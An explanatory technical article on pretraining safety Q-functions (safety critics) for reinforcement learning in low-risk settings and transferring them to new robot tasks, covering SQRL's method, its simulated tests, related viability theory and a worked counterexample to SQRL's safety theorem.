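# Pretraining Safety Q-Functions in Safe Settings and Transferring Them to New Tasks

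## What a safety Q-function is and why it is trained in advance

A safety Q-function gives the discounted probability that an agent will fail in the future if it takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows a certain policy. Safety Q-functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves at a task by trial and error. Some errors are too harmful to allow during learning. A walking robot that falls may break, and a car that leaves the road may kill someone. One solution is to let the agent fail first where failure does little harm, such as in a simulation, and train a neural network there to predict failure. Engineers then use the network to block dangerous actions while the agent learns a new task where failures matter. The main open question is how accurate the network's predictions remain in the new setting.

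### States, actions and Q-functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, the state might consist of its joint angles, tilt and speed. An action would be a set of motor commands, and the reward would rise as the robot's speed approached the one its designers want. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may be partly random. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the agent usually has to discover them by acting. An episode is a run from a start state to some end, such as a fall or a time limit. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the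 current state and action.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets this as the interaction having a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. Under this interpretation, the agent can expect about a hundred more steps with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about three with 0.7.

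A Q-function gives the value of taking action a in state s, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy. This dependence on the policy causes much of the trouble with reusing Q-functions. The value of accelerating out of a bend, for example, depends on whether the driver will brake before the next one.

Q-functions satisfy the Bellman equation, a recursive rule in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action. An agent can therefore learn from single steps, without waiting for each episode to end.

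### The Bellman equation for failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave the agent a second Q-function, which ignores the reward and counts failures, and let the user set a limit on it. They objected to the more obvious method of subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails, using the example of a chemical plant that may explode. The return there is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to treat an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake. The combined total also doesn't show how likely an explosion is. Looking for policies with steady returns does not help either, since they found that the returns of a policy that fails as fast as possible can vary no more than those of a policy that reaches the goal as fast as possible.

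Current versions start from a failure indicator, a label I(s) that equals 1 if the state s counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, prefer such a label to hand-written safety rules. It is easy to tell that a robot has fallen or dropped an object, and hard to write down in advance all the conditions that lead to it. An episode ends at its first failure, so it can never contain more than one, and the expected number of failures is then simply the probability of failing. Srinivasan and colleagues compute the discounted form of that probability with this version of the Bellman equation:

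Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, which depends on the dynamics, and a′ is the next action, chosen by the continuation policy. This is the policy the agent is assumed to follow after the action being scored. E is the average over both s′ and a′. If s is already a failure, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Otherwise, the score is the average score of the next state and action, multiplied by the discount. The equation does not include the reward.

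*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same equation and points out that with a discount of 1, the score is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller discount, as Geibel and Wysotzki had already noted, the score never exceeds that probability and gives more weight to nearer failures. With a discount of 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps contributes only 0.028. A low score may therefore mean that the agent is unlikely to fail, or only that it is unlikely to fail soon.

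A table of scores would be too large for all but the smallest problems, so a neural network, called the safety critic, approximates the safety Q-function. Each recorded step contains a state, an action, the state that followed and a failure label. Training moves the critic's score for the step towards the right-hand side of the equation, which the algorithm computes using a slightly older copy of the network. High scores therefore spread backwards, first to the moments just before a fall and then to the moments before those.

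The critic scores each action before the agent carries it out and compares the score with a safety threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues mask every action that scores above the threshold, which removes it from the policy's choices. In Recovery RL, a second policy trained to lower the risk takes over when an action scores above the threshold.

### The same action, allowed and vetoed

An example shows what the score depends on. An agent on a ledge can leave, which is safe and ends the episode, or stay. If it stays, it falls with probability 0.12 and otherwise remains on the ledge with the same two options. The discount is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.1, the default values of Srinivasan and colleagues.

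"Leave" scores 0. Let q be the score of "stay", and let p be the probability that the continuation policy stays whenever it is on the ledge. The ledge itself is not a failure, so the first term of the equation is 0. A fall scores 1 and happens with probability 0.12. With probability 0.88 the agent is back on the ledge, where it stays with probability p, at a score of q, or leaves, at a score of 0. Hence:

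q = 0.7 × (0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × p × q) = 0.084 + 0.616 × p × q

q = 0.084 / (1 − 0.616 × p)

If the continuation policy stays one time in ten, q = 0.084 / 0.9384 = 0.0895, and the critic allows the action. If the policy stays half the time, q = 0.084 / 0.692 = 0.121, and the critic vetoes the action. The last column of the table gives the undiscounted score, 0.12 / (1 − 0.88 × p).

| Chance of staying at each later step | Score of "stay" now | Verdict at threshold 0.1 | Plain probability of falling |
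|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.084 | allowed | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.0895 | allowed | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 0.121 | vetoed | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.219 | vetoed | 1 |

The ledge and the action are the same in all four rows, and only the agent's later behaviour differs. A critic trained on data from a careful agent will therefore allow an action that a critic trained on data from a reckless one forbids, and both may be perfectly accurate. Passing the threshold also doesn't make an action safe. The real risk, given in the last column, is above one in ten even in the "allowed" rows, and an agent that never leaves the ledge is certain to fall although its score is only 0.219.

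Some researchers remove the dependence on the task policy by assuming that the agent continues as safely as possible. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a critic of this kind. It scores how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it, rather than how probable failure is. On the ledge, the safest continuation is always to leave, as shown in the first row of the table. The drawback is that the score describes an agent that drops its task at once, which a learner in the middle of a task will not do unless something makes it.

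### Where the failures come from

A critic can learn to predict failures only from data that contain some. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent must see enough unsafe behaviour to learn how to be safe, but the more of it the agent produces, the less it has protected itself. When the critic is trained in advance, the failures still occur, but in a source setting where people can tolerate them. The critic can then already predict failures when the agent starts the target task, where failures are not tolerable.

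Simulation is the most convenient source of pretraining data, since a simulated car can crash thousands of times at only the cost of electricity, but the simulated dynamics never exactly match the real ones. An easier task on the same machine keeps the dynamics the same, but the agent may never reach the states that the harder task involves. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention letting the robot move slowly or practise while a person is present. Thananjeyan and colleagues allow for data that people collect under supervision before the agent acts on its own, and their pretraining data include a few deliberate, controlled violations.

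Another source of data is records of past accidents, such as car crashes or the logs of earlier robots. Using them requires no new failures, but researchers don't control what they contain, and a critic trained mostly on failures will be pessimistic. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage at the start, because the critic errs on the side of caution until it has seen how the new agent behaves.

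Besides failures, the data need coverage, meaning that they include the states and actions the agent will meet on the target task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows how a cautious data collector can reduce coverage, using the example of a robot that has to handle a bag. If the training data come from a policy whose only aim is to avoid failure, the robot may never grasp the bag. The critic then gets good at judging the safety policy's own actions, but its training data rarely include actions like dragging the bag along the table, which it will have to judge once the robot has work to do. Since a reckless collector produces scores that are too high for a careful agent, and a careful collector leaves out most of what a working agent does, much of the design of these methods aims to find data between the two.

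### What can change on the way to the target task

In the formal set-up of Srinivasan and colleagues, the source setting and the target task have the same states, actions and failure indicator, but may differ in reward, start states and dynamics. Other work relaxes the requirement that the states, actions and failure indicator match. Each kind of change affects a different part of the Bellman equation.

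A new reward can change the safety score even though the equation does not contain a reward, because an agent with a different goal behaves differently after the scored action, as the ledge example shows. New start states also leave the equation unchanged, but they can put the agent in places that the source data never covered.

New dynamics change the probabilities inside the average, so the correct answer changes too. The dynamics can change even when the environment doesn't. Luo and colleagues give falling battery voltage and worn joints as everyday causes, and observe that the robot often cannot perceive such changes directly. They say the failure states stay the same, so a fall still counts as a failure, but the behaviour that leads to them may become very different.

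A new robot body is a larger change, since it can alter the number of joints and therefore the states and actions themselves. Even when two robots accept the same commands, those commands may not be equally safe for both. Tabbara and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that receives commands only for the motion of its hand. If the links are longer or the joints bend in different places, the same hand path moves the rest of the arm through different space, so one arm may hit an obstacle that the other clears.

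What counts as failure can also change. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) allows training environments to differ in both their dynamics and which states are unsafe, and one of its tests gives the agent a wider car than any it has driven. If wheels on the kerb count as a failure, a wide car can fail at a position near the edge of the road where a narrow car would be fine. This is arguably the hardest case for a safety critic, because it learned all its scores from the old failure labels.

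Designers must also decide whether the critic keeps learning after it is transferred to the target task. A frozen critic keeps its pretrained weights, as in the fine-tuning algorithm of Srinivasan and colleagues, which updates the policy but not the critic. An adapted critic, used by Thananjeyan and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, is trained further on data from the target task. A frozen critic requires no new failures, but its errors about the target task remain. An adapted critic can correct such errors, though some of the most informative corrections come from the failures it is meant to prevent. Results for the two are therefore not interchangeable, because an adapted critic's success on a new robot may be partly due to what it learned after transfer.

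### From risk estimates to reusable critics

Learned safety functions are older than the idea of transferring them to new tasks. Geibel and Wysotzki tested their second Q-function on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid level and the concentrations had to stay within limits with a given probability. Their agent first learned to minimise risk, then gave the reward more and more weight until the risk reached the user's limit. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) learned a safety function that scores an action before the agent takes it, by estimating the worst reward to expect if a backup policy took over afterwards. They tested it on a simplified gas turbine, in which many states look harmless but lead inevitably to damage. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adopted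 Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk. Srinivasan and colleagues note that neither Geibel and Wysotzki nor Hans and colleagues tried to transfer what an agent had learned about safety to a different task or environment. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained in harmless environments and adapted in dangerous ones, but they transferred a model of the dynamics and of catastrophic states rather than a Q-function for failure. Recovery RL appeared in October 2020, as did *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, in which Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained a deliberately pessimistic critic and derived an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training. The same month, Srinivasan and colleagues published SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning", which trains the critic on one task and uses it to constrain exploration on another.

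## Safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL): the method and its tests

SQRL divides learning into two phases. In the pretraining phase, the agent practises a source task, where it can fail as often as learning requires, and learns both a policy and a safety critic. In the fine-tuning phase, it starts the target task with that policy, and the critic restricts its actions from the first step. Srinivasan and colleagues want the limit on failures to hold throughout fine-tuning, because a limit that held only at the end would not prevent the falls a robot takes while learning to walk.

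### Pretraining on the source task

The source task has its own reward, which the agent learns to earn with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC maximises the reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. Srinivasan and colleagues chose SAC because this bonus keeps the agent trying different actions even after it has found one that works, and a critic cannot learn to recognise dangerous actions that the agent has never tried. SAC also stores each step in a replay buffer and reuses this past experience for training.

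Pretraining alternates between two jobs:

1. The agent explores with its unmasked policy, and SAC updates that policy after every step. If the agent fails, it starts again.
2. The agent runs a few episodes with the latest policy, this time masked by the current critic. These episodes go into a second, smaller buffer, and the algorithm uses them to update the critic.

In the masked episodes, the agent samples actions from its policy until it finds one that scores just below the safety threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, an action that scores 0.09 reveals more about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies than one that scores 0.01, because a small error in the critic's score could change whether the action is permitted. If an action near the threshold is more dangerous than its score suggests, the agent will sometimes fail and the score will rise.

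The opposite error is harder to correct. If the critic wrongly gives a harmless action a score of 0.15, the mask removes the action, so these episodes provide little evidence that it is harmless. The critic can then correct the score only by generalising from similar actions. This may be one reason why Srinivasan and colleagues repeatedly had trouble with overly cautious critics.

Pretraining lasts 500,000 steps by default, and the networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each.

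### Why the critic learns from the masked policy

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that training the critic on everything in the large buffer, though simpler, would make it too pessimistic, because the buffer contains the behaviour of every earlier version of the policy, including the almost random one from the start of training. Suppose that an early version of a walking robot takes a careful step, then thrashes its legs and falls. The buffer now contains a careful step followed by a fall, and a critic trained on it learns that careful steps are dangerous. In the masked episodes, the robot usually follows a careful step with more careful steps, so the step's estimated risk stays low. These episodes also match the behaviour the critic will have to judge on the target task, where the mask is always on.

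This solution makes the definition circular. The critic scores an action as if the masked policy will act afterwards, but the mask depends on the critic's scores. The ledge example shows that there may be no consistent answer. Suppose the unmasked policy stays on the ledge half the time and the threshold is 0.1. If the critic allows "stay", the agent will stay half the time at later steps too, so the correct score is 0.121, which is high enough to veto the action. If the critic vetoes "stay", the agent will always leave at the next step, so the correct score is 0.084, which is low enough to allow it. Training can therefore only push the score back and forth across the threshold.

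The implementation avoids this problem by drawing the next action from the unmasked policy when computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With this continuation policy, "stay" has a stable score of 0.121 and the critic rejects it. Srinivasan and colleagues give a different reason for the change. They found that an untrained critic predicts failure for almost every action, so a mask based on it would reject most of the safe actions that earn reward.

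After the change, the critic estimates the risk for an agent that will act without a mask. This risk is usually higher than the risk for the masked agent that will use the critic, so the critic's scores should tend to be too high on the target task. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but it lowers reward.

Second, the argument against old data becomes weaker. If the algorithm draws the next action from the current policy, it doesn't use what the clumsy early robot did after its careful step. Old data can still give the critic a wrong picture of which situations matter, but it distorts the critic's picture of what the agent will do next much less. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues report that the small buffer of recent episodes gave better estimates of failure. This is probably because it concentrates training on the states and actions that the current policy produces.

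### Acting and learning on the target task

At every step of fine-tuning, the algorithm draws several candidate actions from the policy, and the critic scores them. The algorithm discards those that score above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favouring those the policy was more likely to choose. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect in the rest of the episode.

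The threshold is therefore not a strict limit. If the best candidate scores 0.4, the agent takes it, even if that exceeds the threshold. The agent can also choose only from actions its own policy proposes. A driving policy that has never learned to brake hard will rarely propose hard braking, even when it is the only safe action. Recovery RL uses a separate recovery policy for such situations.

Masking changes what the agent does but not what its policy proposes. A policy that kept proposing dangerous actions would leave fewer and fewer candidates to choose from. SQRL therefore also trains the policy to propose safer actions, by maximising the average of this sum:

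reward + entropy bonus + ν × (ε − Q(s, a′))

Here ε is the safety threshold, and a′ is an action drawn from the unmasked policy in state s. The algorithm uses an unmasked action because a masked one would normally pass the threshold, and so would not push the policy toward safer actions. The weight ν is a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during training according to how well the policy meets the threshold. If the proposed actions have an average score of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.1, the bracket equals −0.05. The last term then lowers the total, and ν increases until the policy proposes safer actions. If their average score is 0.04, ν decreases and the reward has more influence.

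When Thananjeyan and colleagues built their own version of SQRL to compare with Recovery RL, they found that the starting value of ν strongly affected performance and needed heavy tuning. This is a drawback for a method meant for settings where failures are serious, because each bad value tried on the target task may cause failures.

The same difficulty applies to the threshold and the discount. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both during pretraining, because trying different values on the target task would be unsafe. In their theory, the threshold is the risk the user is willing to accept, but in practice it is the value that worked best on the source task. A threshold that works well for a robot walking at one speed may be too strict or too loose at a higher speed, and the user cannot find out without risking falls.

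### Whether the critic keeps learning

It is hard to tell whether SQRL freezes its critic or adapts it. The pseudocode for fine-tuning has no step that updates the critic, which suggests that the critic is frozen.

Other passages suggest instead that the safety critic is updated during fine-tuning. When Srinivasan and colleagues compare SQRL with earlier work, they describe a safety layer that can adapt online alongside the policy. A corollary to their theorem assumes that each new policy has a critic computed for it. An appendix compares SQRL on the walking robot "with and without online training of the safety critic" and reports that reward during fine-tuning was much higher with online training because the critic was less pessimistic.

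The published results probably come from a critic whose weights were frozen during fine-tuning, but the description leaves room for doubt. The appendix compares critics with and without online training, which could suggest that the critic was adapted during fine-tuning. However, the caption of the relevant figure places the online training in the pretraining phase, and the same appendix uses "online" for the small buffer of recent episodes. The comparison is therefore more likely to be between two ways of pretraining the critic, either of which could have been followed by fine-tuning with fixed weights.

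### How far ahead the critic looks

Together, the default discount of 0.7 and the default threshold of 0.1 determine how early the critic can give a warning. A failure that is certain to happen k steps from now has a score of 0.7^k:

- six steps ahead, the score is 0.7^6 = 0.118, and the critic vetoes the action
- seven steps ahead, the score is 0.7^7 = 0.082, and the critic allows it

An action that makes failure certain can therefore pass if the failure is at least seven steps away. Episodes in the walking experiments last up to 500 steps, so six steps are little more than 1% of a full episode.

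The agent may still avoid failure, because the critic scores a new action at every step and the score rises as the failure approaches. But six steps must be enough to escape. A light robot that starts to tip may be able to catch itself in that time, but a heavy or fast one may not. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. It has not yet hit anything, but braking will not stop it in time. They call such a state irrecoverable, and a critic is useful only if its warning comes before the agent enters one.

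Sue and colleagues also point out that if the penalty for failure is fixed, discounting shrinks it over time and blurs the difference between safe and irrecoverable states. They propose a penalty that grows with each step at the same rate as discounting shrinks it. Because this penalty would eventually become enormous, they also limit the length of an episode. Their design still needs tuning. In theory, the threshold that separates safe from irrecoverable states is 0, but in one test with a simulated car they used 67.38, which they found by trying different values.

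A low discount also hides small risks that the agent takes repeatedly. Suppose that a robot has the same probability h of falling at every step, whatever it does. Its score q satisfies

q = 0.7 × (h + (1 − h) × q)

At the threshold of q = 0.1, h = 0.03 / 0.63, or 1 in 21. The critic would therefore allow a robot to walk with a 1 in 21 chance of falling at every step, and such a robot would fall after 21 steps on average. If an SQRL agent completes episodes of several hundred steps, its risk per step must be far below 1 in 21.

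Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the scores of critics trained with different discounts on simple navigation tasks. With a higher discount, the scores rose more gradually as the agent approached an obstacle, so the critic could detect danger sooner. If the discount was too high, large scores spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

They settled on discounts between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. By the same calculation as above, these critics can veto actions that lead to certain failure no more than two to eight steps ahead, depending on the settings. The limit is two steps for one maze, with a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, and eight for a robot arm working near a moving obstacle, with a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.25. SQRL's short warning time is therefore fairly typical of such critics.

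### The four transfer tests

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL only in simulation, with three environments and four target tasks.

| Test | Source task | Target task | Failure | Maximum steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Reach a goal near two lava pits | Difference from source not stated | Falling into a pit | 30 |
| Minitaur, speed | Walk at 0.3 m/s | Walk at 0.4 m/s | Falling over | 500 |
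| Minitaur, friction | Walk at 0.3 m/s | The same, with 25% more foot friction | Falling over | 500 |
| Cube | Turn a cube by 90 degrees | Turn it by 135 degrees | Dropping the cube | 100 |

In the bridge test, an agent on a flat surface has to reach a fixed goal while random noise disturbs its movements. The shortest path is a narrow bridge with a lava pit on either side, and a longer path goes safely around both pits. All the methods compared learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling about 1% of the time. The test shows that a critic can protect an agent during learning. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because Srinivasan and colleagues do not say what changed between the source and target tasks.

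They also used this environment to check whether the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. With the noise doubled from its usual level, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. Each agent behaved the same way over several trials, so users can apparently trade safety for speed by changing the threshold.

That number sets both the acceptable risk and how early the critic can veto. If the discount had its usual value for this environment, 0.65, the stricter critic could veto an inevitable failure up to six steps ahead, and the bolder agent's looser critic only up to three.

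The Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, is rewarded for walking close to a target speed and penalized slightly for jerky motor commands. (The published formula adds the gap between the actual and target speeds instead of subtracting it, presumably a misprint.) When the target speed rose from 0.3 to 0.4 m/s, the SQRL agent learned to walk faster and fell about 5% of the time during learning. An agent trained with SAC alone fell about three times as often.

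Fine-tuning lasts 500,000 steps by default, and each episode has at most 500 steps, so there are at least 1,000 episodes. If the percentages refer to episodes, the SQRL agent fell at least 50 times and the SAC agent at least about 150 times. Even 50 falls could destroy an expensive real robot.

Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still works with increased foot friction, but they do not give a fall rate in the text. In another experiment, they randomly varied the foot friction and the masses of the body and legs, and they report that the agent again learned safely. They suggest that SQRL could therefore help robots move from simulation to the real world, but they did not test this.

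The cube test uses a simulated ShadowHand, a robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. In the source task, the hand rotates a cube a quarter turn in one of four directions. The target task adds another eighth of a turn. The SQRL agent dropped the cube less often than any other agent, but the SAC agent received more reward.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lower reward to excessive caution but do not identify its source. There are several possible causes, each of which would need a different remedy. One is the unmasked continuation policy, which tends to raise all the scores. Another is the rule for cases where no candidate passes, since holding a cube still is often the safest action. Poor coverage may also contribute, because a hand that has practised quarter turns may seldom have held a cube at the angles the new task requires.

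### Baselines and ablations

The SAC agent is the most important baseline because it was also pretrained and transferred its policy to the target task. Already knowing how to walk therefore can't be the only reason SQRL was safer. The critic must have made some difference, either during pretraining or afterwards.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with four other methods designed for safety or caution, and gave each of them the same two phases of training:

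- Worst cases policy gradients learns the whole range of possible returns and optimises for the bad ones.
- Ensemble SAC trains ten ordinary critics and uses a cautious estimate of the return based on all of them.
- Constrained policy optimization adds a penalty based on the safety constraint to the policy's objective.
- Risk-sensitive Q-learning, based on the work of Geibel and Wysotzki, includes the estimated risk directly in the objective.

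SQRL had fewer failures than SAC and worst cases policy gradients, and its curves of accumulated failures also compare well with those of ensemble SAC. Srinivasan and colleagues do not discuss the results of the other two methods individually. A detailed comparison with one of them, risk-sensitive Q-learning, would have been useful because their version started from SQRL's pretrained policy and used the safety critic's scores as a penalty. It could have shown how much of SQRL's safety comes from masking and how much from penalising risky proposals.

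SQRL also made learning faster and steadier on the Minitaur. The SAC agent's performance repeatedly dropped sharply because some of the new behaviour it tried made the robot fall, which ends the episode with little reward. An agent that stays upright avoids these setbacks and gets more practice from each episode. Unlike in the cube test, safety did not reduce performance.

Most of the ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method, concern pretraining. Srinivasan and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.05 and 0.15 and found that it affected how stable pretraining was. They also found that the Minitaur fell less often on average during pretraining when the critic was trained online. They say their ablations confirm the value of SAC's entropy bonus for exploration, but their results don't include an experiment with and without the bonus.

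Two comparisons that would help judge transfer are missing. The first would pair the pretrained critic with a new, untrained policy. Because this policy would behave very differently from the one the critic learned about, the test would show how much the critic depends on a familiar policy. The second would pair the pretrained policy with a critic that starts learning only on the target task, to show how many failures pretraining the critic prevents.

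### How large the changes were

The changes from source to target tasks were all modest. The target speed rose by a third, the foot friction by a quarter and the angle of rotation by half. The robot's body, the simulator and the failure indicator stayed the same.

The change in speed is an especially easy test for the critic. A robot must pass through 0.3 m/s to reach 0.4 m/s, and an agent that explores as widely as SAC does probably exceeded its target speed many times during pretraining. The source data may therefore have covered much of what the faster robot did. The change in friction tests whether the critic still works under different dynamics, but it only increases friction, which does not necessarily make walking more dangerous. These experiments show that a safety critic can remain useful when the target task is a somewhat harder version of the source task, but they give little indication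 of how much the tasks can differ before it stops being useful.

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, report that methods of this kind, in which they include SQRL, needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum task. They argue that such methods cannot avoid failures entirely, because the methods learn what is unsafe only by comparing safe trajectories with unsafe ones. Pretraining can move these failures to the source task, but only if the target task is similar enough for the critic's scores to remain accurate there.

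## What proofs say about a critic used on a new task

How much the target task must have in common with the source setting depends partly on which continuation policy the critic assumes. A new reward can make its scores wrong if the critic assumes one particular policy, but not if the critic assumes the agent will continue as safely as possible. New dynamics can make the scores wrong in either case.

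### Separating safety from the task

The argument that safety does not depend on the task comes from viability theory, which studies whether a system can stay within given limits forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a spaceship that can be at one of five heights, numbered from 1 at the top to 5, where it has crashed. At each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall, and gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship can avoid crashing indefinitely from heights 1, 2 and 3, but from height 4 it will crash whatever it does.

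Heights 1 to 3 form the viability kernel, the states from which the agent can always avoid failure. The viable set contains every state-action pair that leads to a state in the kernel. At height 3, for example, only one of the three actions keeps the ship in the kernel. Both sets depend only on where each action leads and which states count as failures, so a new mission doesn't change them.

The same is true of a critic that assumes the safest possible continuation. Its Bellman equation is

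Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E min Q(s′, a′)

where "min" picks the lowest score among the actions available in the next state. The equation contains neither a reward nor a task policy. If the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result, every pair in the viable set scores exactly 0. Any other pair scores γ^k, where k is the longest time for which the agent can put off failure. A threshold of 0 then separates the two groups perfectly.

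*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for value functions that include a penalty for failure. If the reward is zero everywhere, any penalty above zero is enough to recover the viability kernel. If there is also a task reward, the penalty must be large enough to outweigh it. In one example, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. A reward of 1 for being near the right height, at any speed, led the satellite into states from which it could not recover, and preventing this took a penalty of 111. A different reward, which discouraged high speeds, needed a penalty of 136. The required penalty depends on the task, which is a good reason to keep the safety critic separate from the reward.

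*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a strict critic need not reduce the agent's reward. The paper considers a perfect safety filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest safe set. An agent that trains behind this filter never fails, whichever learning algorithm it uses. If the algorithm normally converges, it still does, and the final policy earns as much reward as the best policy that never risks failure. One filter could therefore serve any number of tasks, provided that the dynamics stay the same and every episode starts in the safe set.

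A trained critic, however, is an imperfect filter. In the satellite example, with zero reward and a penalty of 1, the threshold had to lie within 0.0054 of zero to recover the kernel. SQRL's default threshold of 0.1 is far outside that range, and a neural network with errors slightly larger than 0.0054 would confuse doomed states with safe ones. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold for neural networks, because changing the value of one state also changes the values of others.

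Tseng (2021), in *Learning on Safe Value Functions*, tested whether the idea still works with neural networks. The agent first learned to avoid failure without any task reward, then used what it had learned on a new task with the same dynamics. It had no failures on a simulated hovering craft, and 33 times fewer on an inverted pendulum than an agent learning from scratch. The agent also kept its pretrained policy, so the improvement was not due to the critic alone. When the agent could find no safe action, the program recorded a failure for learning purposes without carrying out the action, whereas a real pendulum would have kept moving.

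### What chance does to the argument

Random dynamics cause a further problem. Staying on the ledge always carries some risk of a fall, so a filter that tolerates no risk must forbid it. In many real systems every action carries some risk, so no state is perfectly safe. Massiani and colleagues recommend setting a limit on risk in such cases, but they also show that their result does not generally extend to limits above zero. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead relaxes the definition of a safe state, excluding a state only if failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability.

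When the threshold is above zero, a critic can fail to protect the agent even if the new reward doesn't affect it. On the ledge, a critic that estimates risk under the safest continuation scores "stay" at 0.084 and allows it. If the target task rewards the agent for every step on the ledge, the critic will allow it to stay each time, although the discounted risk of always staying is 0.219.

A critic for one policy also becomes inaccurate when the new reward changes the agent's behavior. If the critic is frozen, this error would remain even with unlimited source data and a perfect network.

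The source policy can also affect where a critic is accurate. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) studies constraints that replace a policy's unsafe action with the nearest viable one. Such a constraint has to recognise only the "critical set", the unsafe actions that lie closer to the policy's preferred action than the nearest viable action does. In a test with a hovering craft and a simple fixed controller, the learned constraint left out 43% of the viable set, yet the craft's actions differed from the best available ones by only 2% on average. When the controller chose actions at random, the constraint left out only 9% after a similar number of samples, because the whole viable set now mattered.

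The critical set changes with the policy, so a constraint that is accurate enough for a robot walking slowly may be wrong about actions that only a fast walker would attempt. This applies even to a critic that assumes the safest continuation. Its correct scores do not depend on the task, but it may have learned from the source data only the scores that the source task required. Varied behaviour in the source setting should make the critic more reusable.

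### SQRL's theorem, premise by premise

Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that the discounted probability of failure on the target task will stay below the safety threshold for every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning. They make these assumptions for the proof but not for their experiments.

**The critic is exact.** After pretraining, it must give the true discounted probability of failure for every state-action pair the agent has experienced, assuming the agent then follows the masked policy from pretraining.

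**Immediate failure is either impossible or fairly likely.** This premise requires that any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, no action may carry a 5% risk of immediate failure. Few physical systems meet this condition. As a robot leans further over, its chance of falling at the next step presumably rises gradually, passing through all the values the premise rules out.

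The theorem requires the source data to include every state and action that the agent meets during fine-tuning. The version in the appendix also requires the pretrained policy to give every action a nonzero probability. Srinivasan and colleagues leave states and actions outside the source data to future work.

**A safe action is always available.** Every non-failure state must have some action with a non-zero chance of leading to another non-failure state. In a deterministic system, this rules out irrecoverable states such as the spaceship's height 4, although these states are the main reason for using a critic that looks ahead. In a random system, even an action that avoids failure one time in a hundred would satisfy the premise, but the critic would veto that action and might leave the agent with no allowed actions.

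### A counterexample on the ledge

The ledge example satisfies all four premises, but the theorem is false there. Suppose the pretrained policy stays one time in ten and the critic is exact. The critic then scores "stay" at 0.0895 and "leave" at 0. Both scores are below the threshold of 0.1, so masking changes nothing. The probability of falling is 0.12, which is above the threshold, as the second premise requires. The agent has tried both actions in the source setting, and leaving is always safe.

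On the target task, the agent earns a reward for each step on the ledge and learns to stay every time. The frozen critic scores each "stay" at 0.0895 and allows it. The agent's discounted risk is 0.219, more than twice the limit in the theorem. Over 20 steps, the agent falls with probability 1 − 0.88^20, or 92%. SQRL's penalty on risky proposals does not help, because 0.0895 meets the threshold and so the weight ν shrinks.

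The proof wrongly assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure scores above the threshold, so the mask must already have removed it. The critic discounts a failure at the next step by γ, so a failure with probability P contributes only γ × P to the score. At a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, P must be above 1/7, or about 0.143, to guarantee a veto. The ledge's failure probability of 0.12 satisfies the proof's premise but is too low to guarantee a veto.

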